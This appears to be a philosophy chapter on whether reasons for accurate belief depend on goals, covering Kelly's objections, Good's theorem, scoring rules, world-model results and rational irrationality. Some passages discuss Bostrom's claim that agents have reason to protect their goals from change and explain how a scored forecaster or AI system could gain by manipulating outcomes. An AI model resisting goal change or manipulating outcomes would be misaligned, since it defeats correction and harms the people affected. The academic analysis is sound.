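If a norm applies to beliefs whether or not anyone follows it, we can't predict from it how accurate those beliefs are. If believers must also be sensitive to the norm, we can predict that they will tend to consider evidence when they deliberate. The version on which believers intend their beliefs to be true supports a similar prediction, since people who want to get something right usually try to find out about it. Whether they succeed depends on their methods and sources.

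Function accounts come closest to predicting that our beliefs will be accurate. If our belief-forming mechanisms have the function of producing true beliefs because natural selection favoured them for doing so, our ancestors' mechanisms must have produced true beliefs often enough to affect survival. That gives some reason to expect similar mechanisms to do so again in similar surroundings. Papineau, who also explains belief by its biological function, thinks beliefs serve to help select actions that will satisfy whichever desires are active. Beliefs can do this only if they respond to the environment and not to what the believer would like to be true. He thinks this is why we are built to respect the evidence we have and can't just believe what we wish. He doesn't limit such design to genetic traits, since selection can also work on traits that people acquire in other ways.

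The prediction is modest, because "often enough" may not be very often, and selection may have favoured our mechanisms for other effects as well. It also rests on the history of selection, and would be just as well supported if we called the resulting states something other than beliefs. A hiker can usually tell whether she could jump across a stream, because people have had to judge such distances for a very long time. On the Moon, the mechanism behind her judgement would have the same function, but she would at first badly misjudge how far she could jump.

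## Whether reasons for accurate belief depend on one's goals

The hiker at the stream wants to stay dry, which gives her an obvious reason to judge its width correctly. Epistemic instrumentalists think that all reasons for accurate belief come from goals in this way. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and justified belief.) In their view, evidence gives people reasons to believe things because following it tends to produce true beliefs, and true beliefs help people get what they want. Willoughby holds in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* that people should respect their evidence because doing so helps them achieve valuable ends. On the opposing, intrinsic view, evidence gives people reasons for belief no matter what they want.

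Philosophers call a reason hypothetical if it depends on what a person is actually motivated to do, and categorical if it does not (Cullity and Gaut, *Introduction*, 1997). Someone who wants to catch the noon train has a hypothetical reason to leave the house, and she loses that reason if she cancels her trip. Philosophers disagree about whether all reasons for belief are hypothetical.

People who follow their evidence generally do better at getting what they want, and Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, uses this to argue for instrumentalism. Instrumentalists think there is reason to follow the evidence because doing so is useful. Cowie argues that everyone else has to accept an embarrassing coincidence, that what we have reason to do also happens to be useful. A defender of the intrinsic view might answer that evidence both gives us reasons and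 is useful because it indicates what is true. That makes the coincidence less embarrassing, but it doesn't explain why indicating the truth should give anyone a reason.

### Kelly's argument from truths a person does not want

The best-known objection to instrumentalism comes from Thomas Kelly's 2003 paper *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), another handout from Berker's course, reconstructs it. Kelly begins with the fact that we offer people evidence without first asking about their goals. An instrumentalist can explain this by saying that nearly everyone wants true beliefs. Kant similarly thought that we can give advice about happiness without adding "if you want to be happy", because everyone does. Kelly therefore looks for truths that somebody does not want:

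1. If evidence gives people reasons for belief only by serving their goals, a person has such a reason to believe p only if having the truth about p would serve some goal of hers.
2. For each person, there are many propositions about which having the truth would serve none of her goals.
3. Evidence can still give her a reason to believe those propositions.
4. So evidence does not give people reasons for belief only by serving their goals.

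Kelly illustrates the second premise with questions he doesn't care about, such as whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child, and whether a certain street in Bakersfield, California, is one-way. He also mentions the ending of a film he hasn't seen, which he would prefer *not* to know. Suppose someone ahead of him in the cinema queue says loudly that the detective did it. Kelly's goal was to stay ignorant, but what he has heard is still evidence about who did it, and it would be odd for him to deny that he has any reason to believe the detective did. Müller and Díaz, in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, count such cases among the most prominent objections to instrumentalism.

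The film example is clearer if we separate a belief from the actions people take to acquire or avoid it. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, describes an athlete who knows that she would perform better if she were optimistic, but has overwhelming evidence that she will do badly. Her pessimism is rational even though it predictably frustrates her goal. It might also be rational for her to *cause* herself to become optimistic, just as it can be rational to cause oneself to act irrationally, but the resulting belief would still be irrational. Similarly, Kelly has good reason to cover his ears in the queue, but if he hears the ending anyway, his wish to be surprised is no reason to believe that someone other than the detective did it.

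### A standing interest in truth

An instrumentalist could insist that everyone has some interest in every truth, although other goals may outweigh it. This explains the film case fairly well, since people usually like to know how a story ends and Kelly's wish to be surprised may be stronger. But it explains the case of Humphrey's family badly, because no other goal competes with the truth there. Even a faint interest should then make Kelly prefer knowing the truth to not knowing it, and he has no such preference.

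*Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* also describes a dilemma that Grimm raises for philosophers who assess beliefs by how well they promote the value of truth. Suppose someone idly decides to count the motes of dust on her desk, gets distracted, and concludes that there are eighteen. If every true belief has value, then so does a true belief about the motes, which Grimm finds deeply implausible. If only true beliefs about interesting matters have value, we have no ground for criticising her sloppy conclusion, although it is little better than a guess. The handout notes that counting the motes might have made her interested in them. A better example would be a belief that someone forms automatically, such as a commuter's belief about the colour of a stranger's umbrella.

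Another suggestion is that if belief aims at truth, anyone who has a belief acquires the goal of having a true one. Kelly thinks this confuses the aim of a thing with the aim of the person who has it. My heart has the aim of pumping blood, but it doesn't follow that pumping blood is one of *my* aims. The comparison is less effective against Steglich-Petersen, who thinks that people who set out to form a belief do aim at truth themselves. But evidence can also bear on a question about which someone has no belief yet, and then she has no belief from which to acquire the goal.

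Kelly assumes that instrumental reasons depend on the goals people actually have. According to the handout, many philosophers now reject this. They would say that I have a reason to raise my hand because I have a *reason* to ask a question, not just because I want to ask one. Someone who accepts this could hold that we all have reason to seek truths we don't care about. But if that reason doesn't depend on what we want, this position is close to the intrinsic view.

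### The usefulness of a general policy

Nobody can tell in advance which truths will matter. A fact about Bakersfield, for example, may become useful to Kelly on a drive through the city. A person who consulted her goals before accepting each piece of evidence would also waste a lot of time. So an instrumentalist can appeal to the usefulness of following the evidence in general. Lockard, in *Epistemic instrumentalism*, distinguishes two versions of the theory that Kelly treats together. On one, rational beliefs comply with rules that promote epistemic ends, such as having true beliefs and avoiding false ones; on the other, the rules promote practical ends. Defenders of either version can appeal to a general policy of following the evidence, although Lockard broadly agrees with Kelly's criticisms.

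A useful policy doesn't always give someone a reason to follow it in a particular case. Locking the car is a good habit, but that gives me no reason to lock a car I am leaving at the scrapyard. Kelly says that true beliefs about his trivial examples would not help him achieve any of his goals, and that false ones would not hinder him. An instrumentalist may reply that people are bad at recognising harmless exceptions and do better to make none. This is often true, but it makes a person's reason to follow the policy depend on how good they are at recognising such exceptions. Sharadin (2018), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, describes the underlying puzzle: if reasons to follow the evidence depend on people's idiosyncratic interests, we should not expect everyone to have them.

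Grimm tries to solve the problem by taking everyone's practical goals into account. The direction of traffic on a Bakersfield street matters to the people who live there, even if it doesn't matter to Kelly. Grimm proposes that people ought to preserve whatever might help others, including accurate information. According to the handout, this principle is implausible because it would forbid crumpling a sheet of paper in case somebody needed a smooth one.

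Instrumentalists might still be able to explain blame by appealing to other people's goals. Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues that people sometimes deserve blame for how they form beliefs and that most forms of instrumentalism have trouble explaining this. We don't usually blame someone merely for choosing a poor means to her own ends. But if others rely on what she tells them, they have grounds for complaint when she believes rumours without checking. This explains blame for beliefs about gossip better than blame for beliefs about the motes of dust, which nobody will ever ask about.

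### Denying that there is a reason

An instrumentalist can also reject Kelly's third premise. Suppose I come across an old newspaper that mentions Humphrey's sister, and nothing in my life depends on whether he had one. Perhaps the newspaper gives me no reason to believe that he did. This sounds absurd, but Sharadin distinguishes what is evidence for what from why evidence gives anyone a reason for belief. An instrumentalist can accept that, whatever I want, the newspaper makes it more likely that Humphrey had a sister, and deny only that this gives me a reason to believe it.

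The position fits well with Steglich-Petersen's *An instrumentalist unification of zetetic and epistemic reasons*, which derives both reasons for inquiry ("zetetic" reasons) and reasons for belief from the principle that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means to it. A detective who has reason to find out who stole the bicycle also has reason to check the fingerprints and to believe what they show. Someone who has no reason to answer a question gets no such reasons from the principle. Papineau's denial that belief has a norm of its own has the same result. Papineau (1999) adds that a person may want the truth for its own sake, in which case she ought to judge accordingly, but only because she wants it.

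Some of the appeal of Kelly's third premise may come from how people acquire beliefs. Someone who hears how a film ends will usually believe it whether she wants to or not, so it is natural to think she had a reason to. The harder case for this reply is a person who reads about Humphrey's sister, has no doubts about the newspaper, and still insists that he was an only child. The instrumentalist can say that her belief goes against the evidence and is probably false, but not that she had any reason to avoid it. Defenders of the intrinsic view think this leaves out her irrationality, while Papineau would say there is nothing more to criticise. So Kelly's argument works against instrumentalists who want to say that evidence gives everyone reasons for belief on every subject, but not against those willing to give up that claim.

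### Whether anyone could stand outside these demands

In *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, Railton (1997) describes what he calls the usual view, that two people with the same evidence and background beliefs have the same reasons to believe a proposition, even if their personal goals differ. He asks whether this view has a principled basis and whether reasons for action could have a similar one. His arguments appeal to what is constitutive of belief and action, so they don't need to assume that everyone happens to want the truth.

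A man might say that he doesn't care about evidence and will simply pursue his goals. If evidence really had no influence on him, then on most accounts he would have no beliefs. Without beliefs he would have no intentions either, like Railton's person who has only wishes. He therefore can't reject the requirement to follow evidence *for the sake of* his goals.

This argument does not require the man to care about truth or even to think that his goals are good. Railton uses the term "Low Brow" for the conception of desire on which a person can want something without judging it good (Esterhazy 2013, *Reasons for Action*). A man with only low-brow desires still needs beliefs about how to satisfy them.

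Instrumentalists also rely on a categorical demand, one that applies to people whether or not they care about it. Cullity and Gaut point out that if I want an end and reasonably believe that something is an acceptable means to it, I am irrational if I neither become motivated to take the means nor give up the end, even if I don't want to be consistent. They compare this with the demand to accept the conclusion of a valid argument or give up one of its premises. An instrumentalist who thinks categorical demands are too mysterious to exist therefore has a problem, since her own theory seems to need one. She could reply that this demand only requires a person's attitudes to fit together and doesn't give her a reason for any particular belief or goal.

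The argument about the man shows that nobody can ignore all evidence and keep acting. But he could pay close attention to evidence about buses, food and money and ignore everything he reads about Humphrey. He would still have plenty of beliefs and could still catch the bus. So the argument supports the claim that any agent, whatever its goals, must respond to some evidence. This is weaker than the usual view that people with the same evidence have the same reasons to believe *any* given proposition.

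### Gaining truth and avoiding error

Wanting true beliefs and wanting to avoid false ones are different goals, as William James emphasised. Someone who wanted only to believe truths could believe both that an unseen coin had landed heads and that it had landed tails, because one of the two would be true. Carr argues that someone who wanted only to avoid error would do best to believe nothing. People need to balance the two goals to form beliefs sensibly.

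Suppose that a true belief is worth 1, a false belief costs 3, and having no belief is worth 0. If a person's credence in p is *c*, the expected value of believing p is:

*c* × 1 − (1 − *c*) × 3 = 4*c* − 3

This is above zero only if *c* is above 0.75. At a credence of 0.8, believing has an expected gain of 0.2, and at 0.7 it has an expected loss of 0.2. In general, if a true belief gains G and a false one loses L, believing has a positive expected gain only when the credence is above L ÷ (G + L). The threshold is 0.5 if G and L are equal, and 0.99 if L is 99 times G. If the departures board is right 98 per cent of the time, the traveller should believe it when the threshold is 0.5 and suspend judgement when it is 0.99.

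Pursuing these two goals can also lead to inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a raffle has ten tickets and exactly one will win. My credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.9, which is above 0.75, so I should believe of each ticket that it will lose. Nine of these beliefs will be true and one will be false, for a total score of 9 − 3 = 6. Yet I know they can't all be true. Anyone who thinks rational beliefs must be consistent needs to add something to the two goals. Kopec (2018), in *A pluralistic account of epistemic rationality*, treats epistemic rationality as practical rationality in pursuit of various epistemic goals, which would leave room for such additions.

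Instrumentalists can say that the balance depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose two guests both have a credence of 0.95 that a cake contains no nuts. The guest with a severe nut allergy should withhold belief, while the other can believe it and take a slice. This conflicts with the usual view, because the guests have the same evidence. But the intrinsic view has a gap here, since the evidence supports a credence of 0.95 without settling whether that is enough for belief.

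One could hold that evidence determines how confident a person should be, and the stakes determine whether that is confident enough to treat the question as closed. Shah and Velleman gave practical considerations a similar role. Suppose a guest with a nut allergy has evidence that supports a credence of 0.95 that a cake contains no nuts. Her allergy is a good reason to refuse the cake, but it doesn't make the cake any more likely to contain nuts, so she should keep her credence at 0.95.

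### Where error costs nothing

On the intrinsic view, a mind ought to believe what the evidence supports about Humphrey's sister even if a mistake would be harmless. As with other norms, this doesn't mean that it will. Even always believing what the evidence supports wouldn't guarantee accuracy. Kelly describes someone who always believes what her evidence supports but investigates further only when the evidence is unwelcome. A shopkeeper could do this by rechecking the accounts for bad months and never for good ones. Each of her conclusions would be reasonable, but together they would make the shop look more profitable than it was.

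Instrumentalism is also a theory about reasons, so it doesn't predict anything on its own. It does if we add that the agent, or whatever process shaped it, responds to the consequences of errors. We often have good grounds for thinking this about a capable agent, since an agent that ignored harmful errors would keep failing. We can then expect its beliefs to be accurate where mistakes would interfere with its goals. Someone who holds the intrinsic view can make the same prediction, because the prediction depends on the consequences of errors and not on where reasons come from.

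Bostrom's sand-counter would fail if it were wrong about the tides or about where the beaches of Boracay end, so we should expect it to get these right. It has no such need to be right about Humphrey's sister. But an apparently useless fact may turn out to matter, so the boundary between the two kinds of fact is not sharp. A theorem about the value of information gives conditions under which free evidence is worth having. If a false belief would benefit the agent, we can't rely on the prediction that its belief will be accurate.

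The bad consequences of a mistake also have to affect the agent's own goals. A weather forecaster has little incentive to improve her forecasts if her mistakes ruin the harvest but she doesn't care about farmers and her salary stays the same. If her employer docked her pay for every wrong forecast, she would have a reason to improve them even if she still didn't care about farmers.

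## Why accurate beliefs help agents with almost any goal

A forecaster paid for accuracy has a reason to forecast well, whatever she means to spend the money on. Some writers on AI think that most goals give an agent a similar reason. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a system able to improve itself would try to become more rational, whether its purpose was to play chess or anything else. Bostrom's broader instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of these is "cognitive enhancement", or improving one's own rationality and intelligence. He expects agents to value many kinds of information for the same reason.

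Omohundro's main argument concerns agents that waste their resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on his paper, he describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could drive in circles forever, always heading for a city she prefers to the one she is in, and never be better off by her own standards. Inconsistent credences can also be exploited, because a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, but Omohundro thinks that a system able to inspect its own design would look for every weakness and remove it, if doing so didn't take too many resources.

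This is a better argument for consistency than for accuracy. A gambler who is certain that grey horses always win will lose most of his money at the races even if his credences are consistent. Bostrom also doubts that consistency is always worth the trouble. An agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, loses little by having inconsistent credences and saves the effort of correcting them.

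Bostrom's claim about information bears more directly on accuracy, but he qualifies it too. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and knowledge takes time to acquire and space to store. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

### Good's theorem

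The statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967, usually gets credit for the mathematical case for seeking information. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also credits L. J. Savage, who reached the result in 1954. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a version earlier, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published sixty years after his death.

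Suppose an agent has to choose between several acts, and can first learn the answer to some question. Good's conclusion is that the agent's expected payoff from learning first is at least as high as its expected payoff from choosing straight away. It is higher if there is any chance that the answer would change the agent's choice. The proof assumes that:

- the information is free;
- learning the answer affects what the agent believes but not how well each act would turn out;
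- the agent updates its beliefs by conditionalisation, so that its new credence in any possibility is its old credence in that possibility *given* the answer;
- the agent then chooses whichever act has the highest expected payoff.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof and describes cases in which these assumptions, or further hidden ones, fail. The proof itself is short. Write Cr(E) for the agent's credence that the answer will be E, and EU(A | E) for the expected payoff of act A if the answer is E. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act to cover every possible answer, so the best it can expect is:

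max over acts A of [ the sum over answers E of Cr(E) × EU(A | E) ]

An agent that learns first can pick a different act for each answer, so it can expect:

the sum over answers E of Cr(E) × [ max over acts A of EU(A | E) ]

An agent that learns the answer to a question can still choose the act it would have picked without it. For each possible answer, the best act is therefore at least as good as that one, so the agent's expected utility cannot be lower if it chooses after learning the answer than if it chooses before.

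Suppose a factory owner has a machine that is faulty with probability 0.5. Running it pays her 10 if it is sound and costs her 20 if it is faulty, while leaving it off pays 0. She can use a free test that gives the right result 90 per cent of the time, whether the machine is sound or faulty. A saboteur with access to the same switch has the opposite payoffs, losing 10 if he runs a sound machine and gaining 20 if he runs a faulty one, which wrecks itself.

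| | Owner | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Running the machine without a test | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 | 5 |
| Best choice without a test | Leave it off: 0 | Run it: 5 |
| Running it after the result "sound" | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | −7 |
| Running it after the result "faulty" | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 | 17 |
| Expected payoff with the test | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 17 = 8.5 |
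| Value of the test | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The test is worth the same to the owner and the saboteur because it changes their decisions in the same circumstances. Without it, the owner leaves the machine off and the saboteur runs it. If the result is "faulty", neither has any reason to change. If the result is "sound", which happens half the time, the owner switches the machine on and the saboteur leaves it off, and each gains 7 by changing.

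The owner has no such reason to adopt the saboteur's *goals*. If she did, she would run the machine only after the result "faulty", and her expected payoff by her present standards would be −8.5. Bostrom points out more generally that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it usually has an instrumental reason to protect them from change. Better information about the machine helps both the owner and the saboteur, but each would do worse by their own standards with the other's goals.

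The same information can be worth much less to someone with different stakes. A manager who gains 10 from a sound machine and loses only 5 from a faulty one would run it without a test and expect a payoff of 2.5. The test raises her expected payoff to 4.25, so it is worth 1.75 to her. If she lost only 1 from a faulty machine, the test would be worth nothing, because she would expect a slight gain from running the machine even after a "faulty" result. Good's theorem shows that, under his assumptions, free information never has a negative expected value, but many truths make no difference to what an agent does. If the test cost 4, neither the owner nor the saboteur would buy it.

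The theorem also concerns what an agent expects given its own beliefs. Suppose the owner thinks the test is right 90 per cent of the time when it is no better than tossing a coin. She expects to gain 3.5 by using it. In fact she will run the machine half the time, with an even chance each time that it is faulty, and lose 2.5 on average. The man who grew up on propaganda may have the same reason to consult his newspaper as other people have to consult a good one. So the theorem explains why agents with different goals would seek information, but whether their beliefs become more accurate depends on whether they already judge their sources correctly.

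Good's proof of the theorem assumed that the agent learns the answer for certain, but Graves extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a gauge in bad light.

### Scoring rules and training by prediction

An agent in Good's theorem chooses to learn because it expects to benefit. Training can make a system's forecasts more accurate without any such choice, provided that it uses a suitable measure of error, such as a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule scores a forecast once the outcome is known. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines a rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the correct one, and strictly proper if every incorrect forecast has a worse expected score.

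The rule most relevant to AI is log loss. The forecaster's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. If she forecasts 0.7, her average penalty is:

−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.611

If she forecasts 0.9, it is:

−0.7 × ln 0.9 − 0.3 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.765

She does slightly better on the rainy days but much worse on the dry ones. A cautious forecast of 0.5 also raises her average penalty, to 0.693. In general, if the true chance is *p* and she forecasts *q*, the slope of her average penalty is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The penalty is lowest there, so log loss is strictly proper.

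Some plausible rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were 1 minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the true chance of rain were 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 would receive only 0.3. A forecaster who wanted a good score would claim to be certain of rain whenever it was more likely than not.

Developers adjust a language model's weights to reduce its log loss in predicting text, so the model's forecasts move towards the frequencies with which words follow one another in the training text. Suppose that in some context the text names Canberra as Australia's capital 70 per cent of the time and Sydney 30 per cent. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of about 1.39. Training would push the second model's forecast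 back towards 0.7, even though Canberra is the capital.

As with the astrology column, the pressure is to predict the text accurately, though this often requires some accuracy about the world too. A model that can tell careful writers from careless ones will predict better if it expects the careful ones to name "Canberra" as Australia's capital. Representing what careful writers know helps it do this across many subjects.

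Log loss penalises every departure from the true chance, but some errors make no difference to how well an agent achieves an ordinary goal. The factory owner should run her machine whenever her credence that it is sound is above two thirds, since her expected payoff is then positive. Her decision is the same at 0.7 as at 0.99. If this were her only decision, she could be badly overconfident without doing any worse. But to do well at many decisions with different stakes, she would need a credence on the right side of many thresholds.

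### What competence at many goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about agents that do well at many such decisions. The paper models the world as a finite set of states. In each state, the agent chooses between at least two actions, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, called transition probabilities. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

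The agent chooses its actions based on the goal it has been given and what has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as carrying out the steps of a repair in order, and it can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine *or* finding an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent's chance of success is at least 90 per cent of the best possible. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

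They show that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out the transition probabilities. If the true probability of some transition is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most:

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When *P* is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth *n* of 101, and at most about 0.034 at a depth of 401. Even when δ is large, the bound shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. An agent that often fails at long tasks, but at a fixed rate relative to a perfect agent, must therefore still be acting on good information about its world.

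The method of recovery works like a series of bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of attempts. The robot chooses between two goals for its next ten attempts, and its first action commits it to one of them. One goal is met if the door opens at most *r* times, and the other if it opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" has a 65 per cent chance of success, so a perfect robot picks that. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance, so it switches. Someone who knew nothing about the door could infer from the switch that it opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time, and more attempts would narrow the range.

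By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate goals has to identify which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal it can achieve or fail at in the next step, and prove that nobody could recover the transition probabilities from its behaviour.

Real agents won't meet the theorem's assumption that they are competent at *every* goal up to some depth. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals. Even so, a simplified version of the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell with depth at about the rate expected from the theorem.

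Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original assumptions. The agent may choose its actions partly at random, and it need not see the whole state of its world. Cifuentes shows that an agent that randomises still needs a world model as long as δ is below one half, although the estimates are less accurate than those from an agent that doesn't randomise. He also shows that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough, so the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals.

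Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. Whether any of this amounts to *belief* is a separate question. The bound is also loose for rare events. When a transition has a probability of 0.001, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error may be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent could meet the assumptions while treating a rare disaster as impossible.

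The agent must also be good at achieving a whole family of goals. Bostrom's sand-counter might satisfy none of the conditions if it could only count sand. But an agent that does satisfy them receives its goal from outside, and it can use the same world model for whichever goal it receives. We can infer a good deal about that world model from the agent's competence, but nothing about which goal it will be given.

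### Models that are right only about what matters

An agent with a narrower range of goals can manage with a model that is false in many respects. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm 2020) makes this precise. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. A common step in planning, the Bellman update, calculates how good a state is from the reward there and the average value of the states that come next. Given a set of policies (ways of acting) and a set of functions that assign values to states, two models are value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for every combination of policy and function.

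Suppose a delivery robot that goes through a revolving door is equally likely to come out in the lobby, which is worth 4 to it, or in the loading bay, which is worth 8. Going through is then worth 6 on average. Now suppose the robot's model predicts that it will always come out in the canteen, which is worth 6. The model is wrong every time about where the robot will be, but it gives the right value for going through the door, so a robot that uses it to decide whether to go through will decide correctly.

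The error shows up when the robot gets a different job. If the loading bay is worth 10 and the other two rooms are worth nothing, going through the door is worth 5, but the model values it at 0. The more goals and ways of acting a model has to serve, the fewer false models are adequate. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, whose agents have to succeed at so many goals that their models can contain very little error.

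Grimm argues that a system with limited memory and computing power should spend them on modeling whatever is useful for planning, and that this principle explains the success of several programs, including MuZero, which learned to play chess and Go without being given the rules. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this with the classical approach, which ignores what a model is for and so may represent aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also holds that a model need capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

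A model trained to predict text has a much broader task than a delivery robot, because errors about anything the text describes, even Hubert Humphrey's sister, make its predictions worse.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Log loss favours the correct forecast only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy and notes that most later work also relies on it. The assumption often fails. For example, a well-known analyst who predicts that a bank will collapse may frighten its customers into withdrawing their money. Researchers call such forecasts "performative". *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) dates the term to 2020, but Armstrong and O'Rorke had raised the problem for question-answering AI systems in 2017.

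A forecast that influences its own outcome can be accurate for the wrong reason. Suppose the bank has a 50 per cent chance of collapse if the analyst forecasts 0.5, and a 99 per cent chance if she forecasts 0.99. Both forecasts would be correct, but her average log loss would be 0.693 for the first and only 0.056 for the second. She would therefore get a better score by starting the panic. She would be like Anscombe's detective if he made his record match the shopping by giving the shopper a note of what to buy.

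The incentive can also favour an inaccurate forecast. Suppose the bank's chance of collapse is 0.3 plus half of whatever probability the analyst announces. The only correct forecast is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0.6, and its average loss is 0.673. If she announces 0.8, the chance of collapse rises to 0.7. Her forecast is now too high, but her average loss falls to 0.639, because making the outcome easier to predict reduces her loss by more than exaggerating increases it.

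Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once she has made it, as 0.6 does here. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 per cent. The researchers show how to design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes, provided the question is yes-or-no and the forecaster's influence is limited. They prove that no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

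Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise finds that strictly proper rules can give experts a reason to manipulate the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model with audits. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes having several predictors compete. A predictor that gains only by beating its rivals has no reason to make the outcome easier to predict, since its rivals would benefit just as much.

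How developers train an AI system determines whether it can reduce its loss by making its forecasts come true. A language model that learns from a fixed collection of text can't change the next word, so it can reduce its loss only by predicting better. If developers instead score a system on events that happen after people have read its forecasts, such as a change in the price of a share it has recommended, it can also reduce its loss by moving the price.

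## When false belief or ignorance serves the agent

Good's theorem about the value of free information assumes that nobody reacts to what the agent knows, that the agent will later choose by its present standards, and that its beliefs matter to it only through the acts they lead to. In many ordinary situations, one of these assumptions is false, and an agent may then do better by its own standards if it stays ignorant, believes something false or becomes irrational. These three conditions are distinct. For example, someone who has no idea how an unseen coin landed is ignorant but not wrong about anything.

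### When other people react

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them, and when the robber tortures him, he asks him to go on because he is in agony. The blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) quotes the passage, in which Parfit concludes that the robber is now powerless, because nothing he does could force the man to open the safe. Parfit calls this Schelling's answer to armed robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

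This is a case of rational irrationality, in which becoming irrational best serves an agent's own goals. It isn't clearly a case of false belief, though, since the man is right that he loves his children and that he is in agony. The drug has broken the connection between what he wants and what he does.

Ignorance could protect him too. Suppose he doesn't know the combination of the safe, and the robber knows this. If someone offered to tell him the combination for free, he would be better off refusing, because learning it would give the robber a reason to threaten him. This protection depends entirely on what the robber thinks. If the robber wrongly believed that the man knew the combination, the man's ignorance would be a disaster for him.

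Sometimes the useful state includes a false belief. There is no point in threatening someone who ignores all threats, including those she would do better to give in to. Parfit supposes that nobody could become like this without believing that it is always rational to ignore threats. On the theory that each person should do whatever is best for herself, she has reason to make herself believe this, even though the theory implies that it is false. The philosopher David Gauthier at first rejected this last point, holding that if we reasonably acquire a disposition because having it will make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. This seems right, because she will die if she ignores a stranger who doesn't know about her disposition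 and sincerely threatens to blow her up.

Parfit adds that it would be best to *appear* to ignore threats while remaining prudent. Gauthier thought people too "translucent" for this, meaning that others can partly see through them. Von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers explain self-deception in a similar way in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that it evolved because people who believe their own false stories don't show the signs of conscious lying. Such people also avoid the mental effort of keeping track of a lie, and may face less retribution if caught. According to the chapter *Deceit and Self-Deception*, that effort seems to be the most important sign of lying between strangers.

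The same chapter defines self-deception as hiding true information from the conscious mind in the unconscious, so the self-deceiver still has the information. Suppose a car dealer convinces himself that a car with bad brakes is safe. If he would happily drive it home, his false belief puts his own life at risk. If he always finds some reason to take the bus instead, the information about the brakes still guides what he does, and the error affects only what he says and consciously thinks.

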